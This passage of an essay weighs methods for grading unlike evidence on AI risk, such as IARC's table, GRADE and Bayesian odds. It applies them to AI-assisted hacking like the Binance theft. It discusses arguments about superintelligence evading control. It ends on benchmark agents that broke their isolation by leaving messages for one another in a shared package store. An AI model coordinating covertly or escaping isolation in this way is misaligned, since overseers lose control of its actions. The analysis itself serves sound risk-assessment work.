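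Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that everyone makes claims about the future and that numbers are clearer than words. She worked for Metaculus, a forecasting website. Its users gave a 34 percent chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine in mid-December 2021 and 70 percent by 11 February 2022, while some commentators still ruled it out. Russia invaded on 24 February. This shows that forecasters can predict an event with few close precedents, but they found out within weeks whether they were right, and nobody can check a forecast of extinction that way.

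One of Hickman's examples is a better argument for using numbers. She imagines someone who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day at 1 percent. After such an attack, this person would raise their estimate of the existential risk to one in a thousand. But a 1 percent chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already implies an overall risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the starting estimate. The mistake is easy to find because she used numbers, and nobody could have found it if she had only written "very unlikely".

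A 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger but sympathises with their rule. Courts exclude rumours even when they are informative, and science has similarly strict norms, which let people with different starting beliefs agree on some facts. The author expects that if governments relaxed those norms, vaccine bans would be a more likely result than careful AI regulation. But the author also thinks the same norms have "a serious chance of getting us killed", because AI changes faster than researchers can study it. For example, METR found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed some programmers down. When its staff tried to study newer tools, participants dropped out or changed what they worked on to avoid doing their usual tasks without AI. The author proposes building a scientific consensus much faster, which seems possible now that there are real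 agents to study.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can show a forecast of 1 percent to be better than one of 0.01 percent, but this doesn't mean the risk is low. They also make a forecast about an event with no precedent when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A panel can accept their criticism of numerical forecasts and still use the arguments behind those forecasts. It would publish the premises with their grades, and present any overall probability as a range of the members' judgements, not as a measurement.

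### A dispute over "evidence-based" argument

*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a forum post from January 2026, made a broader attack. Its Finnish author complained that predictions of imminent human-level AI rest on stories, improvised models and evidence about something else. A story can seem convincing because it is coherent, and the same story can support opposite conclusions. In a recent book, for example, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell of alchemists who die trying to make gold. The author took the gold to stand for godlike AI, which would mean that such AI is impossible to build, but Yudkowsky and Soares meant it to stand for AI that does what people want. On models, the author described watching local politicians adjust the assumptions in railway forecasts until the forecasts supported what the politicians already wanted.

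In the comments, a critic asked what neutral standard separates evidence from non-evidence. The author wanted rigorous studies that other studies corroborate, but agreed that peer review removes only the worst papers and that unreviewed work can be good. The critic agreed that the arguments for early human-level AI had not met a high burden of proof, but said they didn't have to, because leaving things as they are is also a decision with consequences. The author answered that the money could go to causes with proven benefits, and the critic replied that a comparison between two causes is only as certain as the less certain one.

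By the end, the author and the critic agreed that work without peer review can be valuable, and neither thought the case for early human-level AI was proven. They still disagreed about benchmarks, which the author called "a very bad source of evidence" and the critic considered evidence, though not necessarily strong evidence. They also disagreed about who bears the burden of proof, which is a question about whether the evidence is sufficient.

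The post is right that a story adds no evidence to its premises, and a panel should extract and grade those premises. But its main example, the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has turned out to be a fairly good guide to the pace of AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites an assessment in which the scenario's own authors estimated that events had moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as the scenario. That is some support for their premises about speed, but none for the scenario's ending.

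### The sceptics' arguments

Arguments against existential risk need the same treatment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) rewrites three popular ones as premises and conclusions.

According to the "distraction" argument, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy and draws attention away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues found little support for these causal claims. The release of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the worry. They also note that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. More basically, extinction might still be likely even if talk of it is a distraction.

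Supporters of the "human frailty" argument hold that AI threatens humanity only through human failings such as carelessness and malice, so reducing those failings is enough. If "failings" covers every mistake, the premise is true of all technology and gives no guidance. With a narrower definition, people may have to study how AI could take over to learn which mistakes matter.

The "checkpoints" argument is the strongest of the three. Before a superintelligent system could cause disaster, people would have to build it, let it control what it needs to operate, perhaps give it access to weapons, and fail to switch it off. They could stop at any of these points. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people may not recognise a dangerous system before they finish building it, and that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause proposed in the March 2023 open letter. They also argue that a finished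 superintelligence could copy itself or hack into whatever it needed. They do not raise a further objection, which is that the argument shows only that people *can* prevent disaster and leaves open whether they will.

Their reply has a weak premise of its own. They define superintelligence as far better than humans at nearly everything, and infer largely from that definition that it could evade human control. If AI improves gradually, people will first face many systems with uneven abilities, and may catch those in time, as they did in July 2026. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter.

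All three arguments get a weak grade as reasons to ignore existential risk. That does not raise the grade of Carlsmith's argument, since the arguments on both sides can be weak.

### Are expert ratings evidence?

When arguments are inconclusive, a panel may be tempted to ask more experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent exercise of this kind, a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. 214 people completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

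For each risk in their own field, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if organisations and governments took no new measures. AI with dangerous capabilities came highest at 21.5 percent, just above weapons and cyberattacks at 21 percent. With practical, affordable measures in place, both fell to about 12 percent. Environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power also stayed above 10 percent, and no risk fell below 5 percent.

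These numbers are less alarming than they look because the definition of "catastrophic" is so broad. Hurricane Katrina would qualify, since it cost about $160 billion by Carlsmith's figures. Forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030. A panel also can't add up the probabilities of the 18 risks, because the risks overlap and the study did not collect estimates of the chance that at least one would happen.

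The sample may also have raised the figures. Some participants nominated themselves, and people rated only the risks they specialised in, which they may find especially worrying. Of those the researchers invited directly or through colleagues, 20 percent took part. The study gives a range of 16.9 to 26.4 percent around its highest estimate, but that range reflects differences among the experts, not how far all of them might be wrong.

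Saeri and colleagues say that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Expert belief can still be evidence if the experts know something the panel does not. A doctor's opinion of a patient's chances is valuable because the doctor has seen what happened to many similar patients. Cybercrime specialists have some experience of this kind, but nobody has seen how a contest with a misaligned superhuman system turns out. The experts disagreed more about risks without precedent, such as misalignment, than about risks with a history.

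The panel can also count the same evidence twice if it counts both a rating and the research behind it. If 100 experts have read the same five papers, their ratings are not 100 independent pieces of evidence. Participants' written reasons are often more useful than their scores because the panel can check the reasons. The panel could treat the survey as strong evidence of what these experts believed in late 2025, moderate evidence about familiar risks such as cyberattacks, and weak evidence about the probability of unprecedented risks.

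### The record of AI forecasts

Forecasts of AI progress, unlike forecasts of extinction, can soon be checked. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that skill at predicting AI milestones is measurable. In October 2026 Todd, a writer on AI, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months or so with what had happened, and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

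| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
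| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem in mathematics such as a Millennium Prize problem (median of over 1,000 researchers) | About 2054 | Apparently a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and hundreds of other open problems by October |

The errors did not all go one way. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Todd also chose which forecasts to score, and several of them depend on the same trend, so they are not separate mistakes.

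Other forecasters did better on some of the same questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast in one survey was 40 percent on FrontierMath for 2025, and the result was 40.7 percent. The median was also fairly close on most other benchmarks, but it was 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Overconfidence may be a more general fault than pessimism. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked readers for ranges they were 90 percent sure would contain the answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them could be right.

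An earlier post on Planned Obsolescence found that language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. This goes against advice that Muehlhauser (2016) often encountered when he studied earlier AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, which was to discount the field's promises because it had repeatedly overhyped itself. An expert who still discounts every forecast of rapid progress because of past hype is therefore relying on an outdated pattern.

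The record also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that anyone who does use estimates of extinction risk should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', because the superforecasters have since done worse than the experts at predicting AI progress. This matters because, as Cotra observes in *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan*, people who expect AI to speed up research more also tend to think it is more dangerous. A superforecaster who gave a low figure in 2022 because powerful AI seemed far away now has good reason to raise it, but the benchmarks are much less informative for one who expected powerful AI soon and trusted people to control it.

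## Choosing a rule for combining unlike evidence

Once a panel has graded every stream of evidence for a claim, the grades may differ. Suppose an evidence profile shows weak evidence of documented harm, strong test results and a moderate forward-looking argument. A member who goes by the lowest grade will call the overall evidence weak, one who goes by the highest will call it strong, and one who takes the average will call it moderate. These members may agree about every item in the profile and differ only in their weight-of-evidence convention.

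All three of these simple rules have serious faults. The lowest grade is right for the premises of a single argument, but it is too strict across streams of evidence, since a new system may have no documented harms only because few people have used it yet. With the highest grade, contrary evidence can be overlooked because one stream is impressive, and an average can treat missing evidence as evidence of safety. Health agencies have had to find better rules because they routinely combine studies of patients, rats and cells.

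### The cancer agency's table

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) judges whether chemicals, viruses, occupations and other exposures can cause cancer. In the preamble to its reports, IARC (2019) sorts evidence into three streams: studies of cancer in people, studies of cancer in laboratory animals, and mechanistic evidence about how an exposure acts on the body, such as by damaging DNA. Specialists in each stream assess the studies and propose a grade. The whole working group then meets to revise the grades and combine them.

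Human evidence is "sufficient" if studies show an association with cancer and the group can rule out chance, bias and confounding (a hidden common cause) with reasonable confidence. It is "limited" if a causal explanation is credible but the group cannot rule out all three, and "inadequate" if the studies are poor, inconclusive or missing. Animal evidence is usually sufficient when a substance causes malignant tumours in two species, or in two independent studies of one species. Mechanistic evidence is "strong" when results from several experimental systems agree.

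The table below simplifies IARC's own. It leaves out animal tumours that arise in ways that do not occur in people.

| Human evidence | Animal evidence | Mechanistic evidence | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Not needed | Not needed | Carcinogenic (Group 1) |
| Limited or inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in exposed people | Carcinogenic (Group 1) |
| Limited | Sufficient | Any other result | Probably carcinogenic (Group 2A) |
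| Limited | Less than sufficient | Strong | Probably carcinogenic (Group 2A) |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in human cells or tissues | Probably carcinogenic (Group 2A) |
| Limited or inadequate | Not needed | Strong evidence that the substance belongs to a class with known or probable carcinogens | Probably carcinogenic (Group 2A) |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Not strong | Possibly carcinogenic (Group 2B) |
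| Inadequate | Sufficient | Not strong, or strong only in experimental systems | Possibly carcinogenic (Group 2B) |
| Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Strong | Possibly carcinogenic (Group 2B) |

Strong mechanistic evidence can raise a classification even when the human evidence is inadequate, and how far depends on where researchers found it. A substance that clearly causes cancer in animals stays in Group 2B if the strong mechanistic evidence comes only from experimental systems such as animals. The same evidence from human cells moves it to Group 2A, and evidence from exposed people moves it to Group 1. In 1994 IARC put ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals use to sterilise equipment, in Group 1 despite limited human evidence, because the gas damaged the chromosomes of workers who handled it.

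Mechanistic evidence can also lower a classification. Saccharin causes bladder tumours in rats, but by a process that does not happen in people, so in 1999 IARC moved it from Group 2B to Group 3, "not classifiable". IARC notes that Group 3 often reflects gaps in research, so the classification does not mean a substance is safe.

The groups show how strong the evidence is, not how large the risk is. Tobacco smoke and processed meat are both in Group 1, though smoking is far more dangerous. The preamble lets a working group depart from the table in exceptional cases if it explains why.

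### Rating evidence up and down in medicine

Doctors who write treatment guidelines often use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). They rate the evidence for each outcome separately, because the same trials can be better evidence about one outcome than another. For example, knowing which patients received a drug may affect whether doctors diagnose a stroke, but it can hardly affect whether they record a death.

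The rating has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. A summary from the RECOVER Initiative, which writes resuscitation guidelines for vets, gives the starting points. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. A panel can then lower the rating by one or two levels for each of five problems:

- risk of bias, meaning flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies;
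- inconsistency, when results differ for no known reason;
- indirectness, when the studies concern other people, treatments or outcomes than the ones in question;
- imprecision, when there are too few data for a narrow estimate;
- publication bias, when unfavourable results have probably gone unpublished.

It can raise the rating when the effect is large, when the effect grows with the dose, or when the likely hidden factors would have masked the effect rather than created it. The last condition applies, for example, when patients who took a drug did better than other patients despite being sicker at the start.

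In one of the handbook's examples, the rating for three randomised trials of back surgery fell from high to low because patients were not properly assigned at random and the people judging the results were potentially biased. In another, the rating for eight observational studies of a flu drug fell from low to very low because none allowed for differences in age or health. The evidence on smoking and lung cancer would start at low, since nobody has assigned people at random to smoke for decades, but the effect is large enough to raise the rating to high.

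GRADE also shows why a panel should look for hidden differences between studies that seem to agree. Trials of the painkiller rofecoxib appeared consistent about heart attacks until researchers separated out those in which an outside committee had judged the heart attacks. In those trials the drug almost quadrupled the risk, while the rest showed no clear effect. A panel on AI could likewise compare tests that developers scored with tests that outsiders scored.

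These steps leave much to judgement. One panel might keep a high rating for evidence with small problems in three areas, while another might lower it to moderate. The handbook accepts this and says the method's value is that it makes panels state their judgements openly.

### Bayesian updating

Bayesian updating has no categories. A panel starts with a probability that the claim is true and revises it for each piece of evidence. The arithmetic is easiest with odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

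posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose one in ten patients with a certain rash has a disease, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. A blood test comes back positive for 80 percent of people with the disease and 16 percent of people without it, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 5. It raises the odds to 5 to 9, or a probability of 36 percent. A positive result from a second, independent test with the same accuracy would raise the odds to 25 to 9, or a probability of 74 percent.

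But suppose the false positives come from a harmless antibody that confuses both tests. A healthy person who tested positive once will then probably do so again. The second likelihood ratio has to take account of the first result:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(*E*₁ if true) / P(*E*₁ if false) × P(*E*₂ if true, given *E*₁) / P(*E*₂ if false, given *E*₁)

*E*₁ and *E*₂ are the two results. If, among people who tested positive once, 80 percent of the sick and 64 percent of the healthy would test positive again, the second ratio is only 1.25, and the probability rises from 36 percent to 41 percent, not 74 percent. If the second laboratory copied the first one's result, the ratio is 1 and the probability does not change, so a panel that multiplied by 5 both times would be counting the same evidence twice.

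Dependence can also make evidence stronger. Suppose a thief needed both a key and a code. Half the innocent staff had the key and half knew the code, but only one in a hundred had both. Having the key and knowing the code each have a likelihood ratio of 2. Multiplying these as if they were independent gives 4, but the correct combined ratio is 100.

With this method, a panel can use any evidence for which it can estimate the two probabilities, and can see exactly how much each item contributed. But for most AI risks nobody can measure those probabilities, and the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case declined to estimate them.

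### Reliability, relevance and consistency

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) does not impose one rule on its panels for combining evidence. In *Guidance on the use of the weight of evidence approach* (2017), Hardy, Benford and colleagues explain that a panel sorts the evidence into lines of similar type, weighs each line and then integrates them. The panel considers reliability (how far the information is correct), relevance (how much it would help to answer the question if it were entirely correct) and consistency (how compatible the different lines are).

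Assessing reliability and relevance separately prevents a common confusion about what "weak" evidence means. A carefully run benchmark of programming skill may be very reliable but almost irrelevant to whether a model obeys its operators. An anonymous account of a model disobeying them would be relevant but unreliable. When an engineer and a social scientist both call such evidence "weak", one may mean that it is unreliable and the other that it is irrelevant.

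When lines of evidence conflict, Hardy and colleagues advise panels not to dismiss the inconvenient ones as unreliable. The lines may conflict because they differ in reliability or relevance, but also because the panel has treated two questions as one.

The guidance also distinguishes standalone lines of evidence, each of which could answer the question alone, from complementary lines, which answer it only together. Two surveys of the same harm are standalone, while data on a substance's toxicity and on how much of it people eat are complementary, because a risk requires both. This distinction resolves much of the dispute over whether to use the lowest or the highest grade. A panel should use the grade of the weakest line when the lines are complementary, but a strong standalone line can support a finding even if the others are weak.

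EFSA wants panels to give the range of answers that remain possible and, where they can, how probable each is. Panels should not reduce this range to a single answer unless decision-makers have agreed how much support is enough. If a panel cannot put any limits on a probability, Hardy and colleagues say it should consider whether the evidence supports any conclusion.

### Why two agencies disagreed about glyphosate

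In March 2015 IARC classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic. That November EFSA concluded that it was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans. Two later comparisons of the assessments disagree about why the agencies reached different conclusions. *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity*, written by scientists who had worked on the European side, attributes the split to differences in the agencies' evidence, methods and overall aims. *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent* (Chartres, Sass and colleagues, 2022) criticises the regulators. Its co-author Kurt Straif headed IARC's classification programme in 2015.

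The agencies accepted different animal studies as evidence. IARC uses only public evidence, so for company experiments it relied on summaries published by other official bodies. The European assessors had the full company reports, which covered more studies of rats and mice. IARC's rule let outsiders check its work, while the European rule gave assessors additional data, which outsiders could not see. A panel on AI faces the same choice when it decides whether to use developers' confidential tests.

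Both agencies used the same published human studies, so differences in which studies they admitted cannot explain their disagreement about people. IARC graded the human evidence "limited". The European assessors thought it too contradictory even for that grade, partly because they considered a link biologically implausible. Both agencies judged plausibility from the animal and mechanistic evidence, but they reached opposite views. Their disagreement about animals therefore affected the grade for people too, and combining the two grades as if they were independent would count that disagreement twice.

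Assessors also differed most in how they weighed the animal evidence. In some studies tumours became more common as the dose rose, but no single dosed group had significantly more than the undosed animals. Chartres and colleagues report that EFSA and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) treated this as a reason to discard the finding, although under the EPA's own guidelines either a significant trend or a significant difference from undosed animals is enough to rule out chance. Requiring both makes it easier to miss a real effect. The European assessors answered that most results were negative, and that the positive ones were inconsistent and appeared only at excessive doses. Chance is a real concern because researchers check many organs in both sexes. In 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5 percent level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 64 percent.

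The third possible cause is that the agencies answered different questions, one about hazard and the other about risk. A hazard is something that can cause cancer, and a risk is the probability that it will do so at a given exposure. Chartres and colleagues conclude that this difference was not a main cause of the split, and EFSA's wording supports them, since EFSA also reached a conclusion about hazard. The distinction does, however, help explain a 2016 finding by a joint panel of the World Health Organization and the UN's food agency that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer risk through diet. That finding and IARC's could both be true, because the panel assessed risk and IARC assessed hazard.

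Grading each stream of evidence therefore mattered more than combining the grades. IARC had graded the human evidence as limited, the animal evidence as sufficient and the mechanistic evidence as strong, including in human cells. Under the 2019 table, lowering any one of those grades by a step leaves glyphosate in Group 2A. Lowering two puts it in Group 2B, and lowering all three, as the European assessors in effect did, puts it in Group 3.

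The dispute continues more than a decade later. Henderson reports in *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data* that the European Chemicals Agency has reviewed a new study and still holds that glyphosate does not need a cancer classification. Gillam (2026) reports in *EPA and HHS Teaming Up on Expanded Review of Glyphosate Weedkiller Safety* that US officials expanded their own review in September 2026. In November, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health released three preprints that link glyphosate to cancer. The Center for Biological Diversity welcomed the result in *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026). The blogger Health Nerd replied in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer* (2026) that the preprints contained no new data.

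In other cases the choice of method or type of evidence changed the result more directly. Between 2016 and 2018 four agencies set guidance values for PFOA, an industrial chemical, in human blood. The two that relied on animal studies arrived at 89 and 30 nanograms per millilitre, and the two that relied on human studies at 9 and 2. In 2002 IARC and California's health department reviewed the same human studies of magnetic fields from power lines. IARC found a possible link with one cancer, childhood leukaemia, while California combined the results statistically and found possible links with three.

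### Adapting the conventions to forward-looking arguments

A panel on AI could use IARC's table by treating documented harms like human studies, tests like animal studies, and arguments like mechanistic evidence. The last comparison is the loosest. IARC looks for ten "key characteristics" of carcinogens, such as damaging DNA or suppressing the immune system, which researchers identified by studying confirmed human carcinogens. No comparable set of confirmed AI catastrophes exists, so a panel would have to propose characteristics, such as a model's ability to find security flaws or hide its actions from a monitor, and check whether they predict smaller incidents. Until it had done so, a "strong" argument would lack the experimental record that makes strong mechanistic evidence convincing.

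IARC's rule about classes of substances would transfer better to AI. If a model has already broken into outside systems, assessors could apply some of its classification to a new model that closely resembles it, before anyone has tested the new one.

The streams also overlap more in AI than in cancer research. Arguments about power-seeking take some of their premises from tests, so a table that raises a finding when tests and arguments agree may count the same experiment twice. To prevent this, the panel could enter each experiment once, under tests, and grade the argument only on what it adds.

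GRADE has no starting level for arguments, and its handbook excludes expert opinion as a category of evidence because an opinion is an interpretation of other evidence. Tests of existing models would count, but they would lose one or two levels for indirectness when used to support a claim about later models. Most claims about future systems would end up at low or very low, so the rating could not distinguish a well-supported argument, such as Arrhenius's about carbon dioxide, from unsupported speculation. A panel could start arguments at low and raise them when every premise has independent support or a risky prediction comes true. But a "high" rating in medicine means the true effect is probably close to a measured estimate. An argument often supplies no estimate, so officials who know the medical ratings could misread the new ones.

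Bayesian updating can be applied to an event that has never happened, but an argument about that event is not an observation with a likelihood ratio. An argument connects premises to a conclusion, so the panel should use it to build the prior and then update on tests and incidents. Members who had already raised their prior because of a famous incident would have to leave that incident out of the updating. The panel would also lose the usual check on a prior, which is how often similar claims have proved true. It could publish the likelihood ratios and show the result for several priors, so that readers who start from different probabilities can apply the same evidence.

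EFSA's framework is the easiest to adapt because the premises of an argument are complementary lines of evidence. The panel can assess the reliability and relevance of the support for each premise. But two panels could follow the framework faithfully and still reach different findings.

### The two levels now used for AI

Most assessments of AI risk use a much simpler method. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested in 2024, sorts risks into two levels of evidence taken from an earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. The first level, clear and established evidence of harm, covers scams, sexual images made without consent, child sexual abuse material, bias, unreliable output and privacy violations. The second, unclear but growing evidence, covers large-scale effects on jobs, AI-enabled hacking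 or biological attacks, and loss of control.

A legislator can understand this in a minute, and it rightly includes risks that have not yet harmed anyone. But the second level groups risks with very different evidence. Effects on jobs are there because of payroll records of millions of workers, and loss of control is there because of laboratory experiments and the July 2026 break-in. An official cannot tell from the label whether better data, a new kind of test or a better argument would do most to resolve the uncertainty about a particular risk.

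There is also no rule for moving a risk from one level to the other, and neither level fits a risk that research has made less credible. "Growing" describes how the evidence is changing, and evidence can grow for years without becoming strong.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that policymakers should not wait for harm, since nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would be destructive. But that prediction rests on well-tested physics, unlike predictions about advanced AI. Their report accepts predictions as evidence, but its two levels cannot show how good a prediction is.

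### How a panel should choose

A panel should choose its rule before it sees the grades, because members who know the grades can work out which rule would give the answer they want. Members of an AI panel will already know much of the evidence, so the chair could show them made-up sets of grades instead. They might discuss what to conclude when the evidence from documented harm is weak, the evidence from tests is strong and the theoretical argument is moderate, without knowing whether the risk is bias or biological weapons.

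Hardy and colleagues list seven criteria for comparing methods: time, the amount and nature of the evidence, available guidance, expertise, transparency and reproducibility, treatment of uncertainty, and ease of understanding. They note that nobody has formally tested the list. The table uses five of these criteria.

| Criterion | Table like IARC's | GRADE | Bayesian updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Long, since IARC announces topics about a year ahead and meets for eight days | Moderate, once someone has reviewed the studies | Short for a few independent items, long for dependent ones |
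| Expertise | Specialists in every stream | Training in study design | Statistics, and practice in estimating probabilities |
| Transparency | Anyone can look up how the grades produce the finding | The panel explains each change of level | Every number is visible, but some may be guesses |
| Uncertainty | Categories without probabilities | Levels of confidence | Probabilities or ranges |
| Ease for officials | High, though they may mistake strong evidence for a large risk | Fairly high | Low for people who rarely use odds |

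The panel should then test the candidate rules on past cases whose outcomes are known, using only the evidence available at the time. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that gases from spray cans and refrigerators would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Nobody had measured such a loss, but laboratory chemistry supported their premises, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. A rule that would have dismissed the 1974 argument is too strict. The panel should also test the rules on warnings that were followed by little harm. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing its full GPT-2 language model because it feared misuse. When it released the model nine months later, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

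The choice of test cases can decide which rule scores best. Chartres and colleagues draw on two European reports that document dozens of hazards on which governments acted decades too late. If a panel tested its rules only on those, a rule that called everything dangerous would get a perfect score. Some outcomes are also ambiguous, because a warning may have prevented the disaster. Tossing a coin would get at least seven of ten cases right about 17 percent of the time, so a small trial can expose a bad rule more easily than it can identify the best one.

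Before grading begins, the panel should record which rules it tried, how each performed, why it chose one and which members objected. It should also include an exception clause like IARC's, since no table covers every combination of evidence. A panel that uses the exception should publish the result the rule would have given and its reasons for departing from it. If the panel often needs exceptions, it should finish the current assessment under the chosen rule and change the rule for the next one.

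## Assessing two risks under three different rules

The choice of rule noticeably affects how we assess the claim that AI materially increases the harm from cyberattacks and the claim that AI agents could cause severe harm by acting outside their operators' control.

Suppose a panel first makes the wording more precise. For cyberattacks, it compares today's attackers with attackers who had only the tools of 2022, and it counts any AI that played a part, including the victim's own AI. For loss of control, it defines severe harm as at least $1 billion of damage, or injury on a comparable scale, and it considers the agents that developers run now or will probably run by 2030.

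### How much did AI matter in the Binance theft?

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises the company's own account. In June, an engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance replaced his computer, but the thieves had already learned who his colleagues were. In September, they contacted another engineer, who was looking for a job. They put him through several rounds of fake interviews, then sent him a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October, they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two more developers. Nine days later, they emptied the wallets with stolen credentials. By 3 November, about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North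 Korea denies it.

People blamed AI before Binance had published any of this. *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported one such warning the day after the theft. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said that AI was making hacking "so much easier now", according to *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (24/7 Wall St., 2026). His opinion should carry little weight, because Binance looks less careless if the thieves used AI.

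Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, saw no evidence that AI agents had carried out the attack, but thought its speed suggested that the thieves had used AI to improve their methods. Speed is weak evidence of AI use, because an ordinary script can also move money in minutes. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, describes thousands of seemingly automated transfers, but these are also weak evidence because an ordinary script could have made them.

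Ori Segal took the opposite view in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He said that the victim's AI was the new element and that no other step required a model. Segal runs a security company whose software looks for suspicious activity in video calls, so he has a reason to stress the fake interviews, but his description fits what Binance published.

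Even if Segal is right, AI's share of the loss could be anything from none to all of it, depending on whether the thieves could have reached the other two developers without the internal tool. They already controlled one engineer's computer when they used it. Records of what the tool did might settle the question, but Roberts reports that the thieves destroyed some of Binance's logs.

Other cases also fail to combine a large loss with a clear role for AI. Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies, which indicate that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real operations. Fox, who helped write their report, notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that its previous edition had discussed the risk in largely hypothetical terms. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, AI agents did the hacking themselves, but the known damage was small.

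### Tests of hacking skill and the race to patch

The tests are more informative. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index of hacking skill. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack.

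Skill at finding new flaws is harder to judge. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262 percent above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic's programme for securing software offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the increase may partly reflect a bigger budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, heavily audited software that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools.

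The panel's claim depends more on the trend than on whether Mythos Preview was ahead of it. Even a model exactly on the trend would be a large improvement over the tools of 2022.

The bigger weakness is that benchmarks do not measure damage. One benchmark in the index switches off standard protections. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks, and Epoch AI notes that the model completed one that no other model had, in three of ten attempts. But the journalist Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

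Epoch AI argues that if these abilities become widely available, organisations will have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. Many organisations are slow to do so. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals two months after Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it used. But defenders can use AI too. Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an open-weight model helped it reconstruct the July attack in hours instead of days. It had tried commercial models first, but their safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The premises of this argument are well supported, but nobody has shown that attackers will gain more from AI than defenders will.

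| Stream | Grade for "AI materially increases harm from cyberattacks" | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Documented harms | Strong that attackers use AI, weak that it adds much harm | The largest loss has the most disputed cause |
| Test results | Strong for exploiting known flaws, weak for resulting damage | Simulations rarely include good defences |
| Forward-looking arguments | Moderate | Many organisations patch slowly, but defenders also use AI |

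### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks are unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages.

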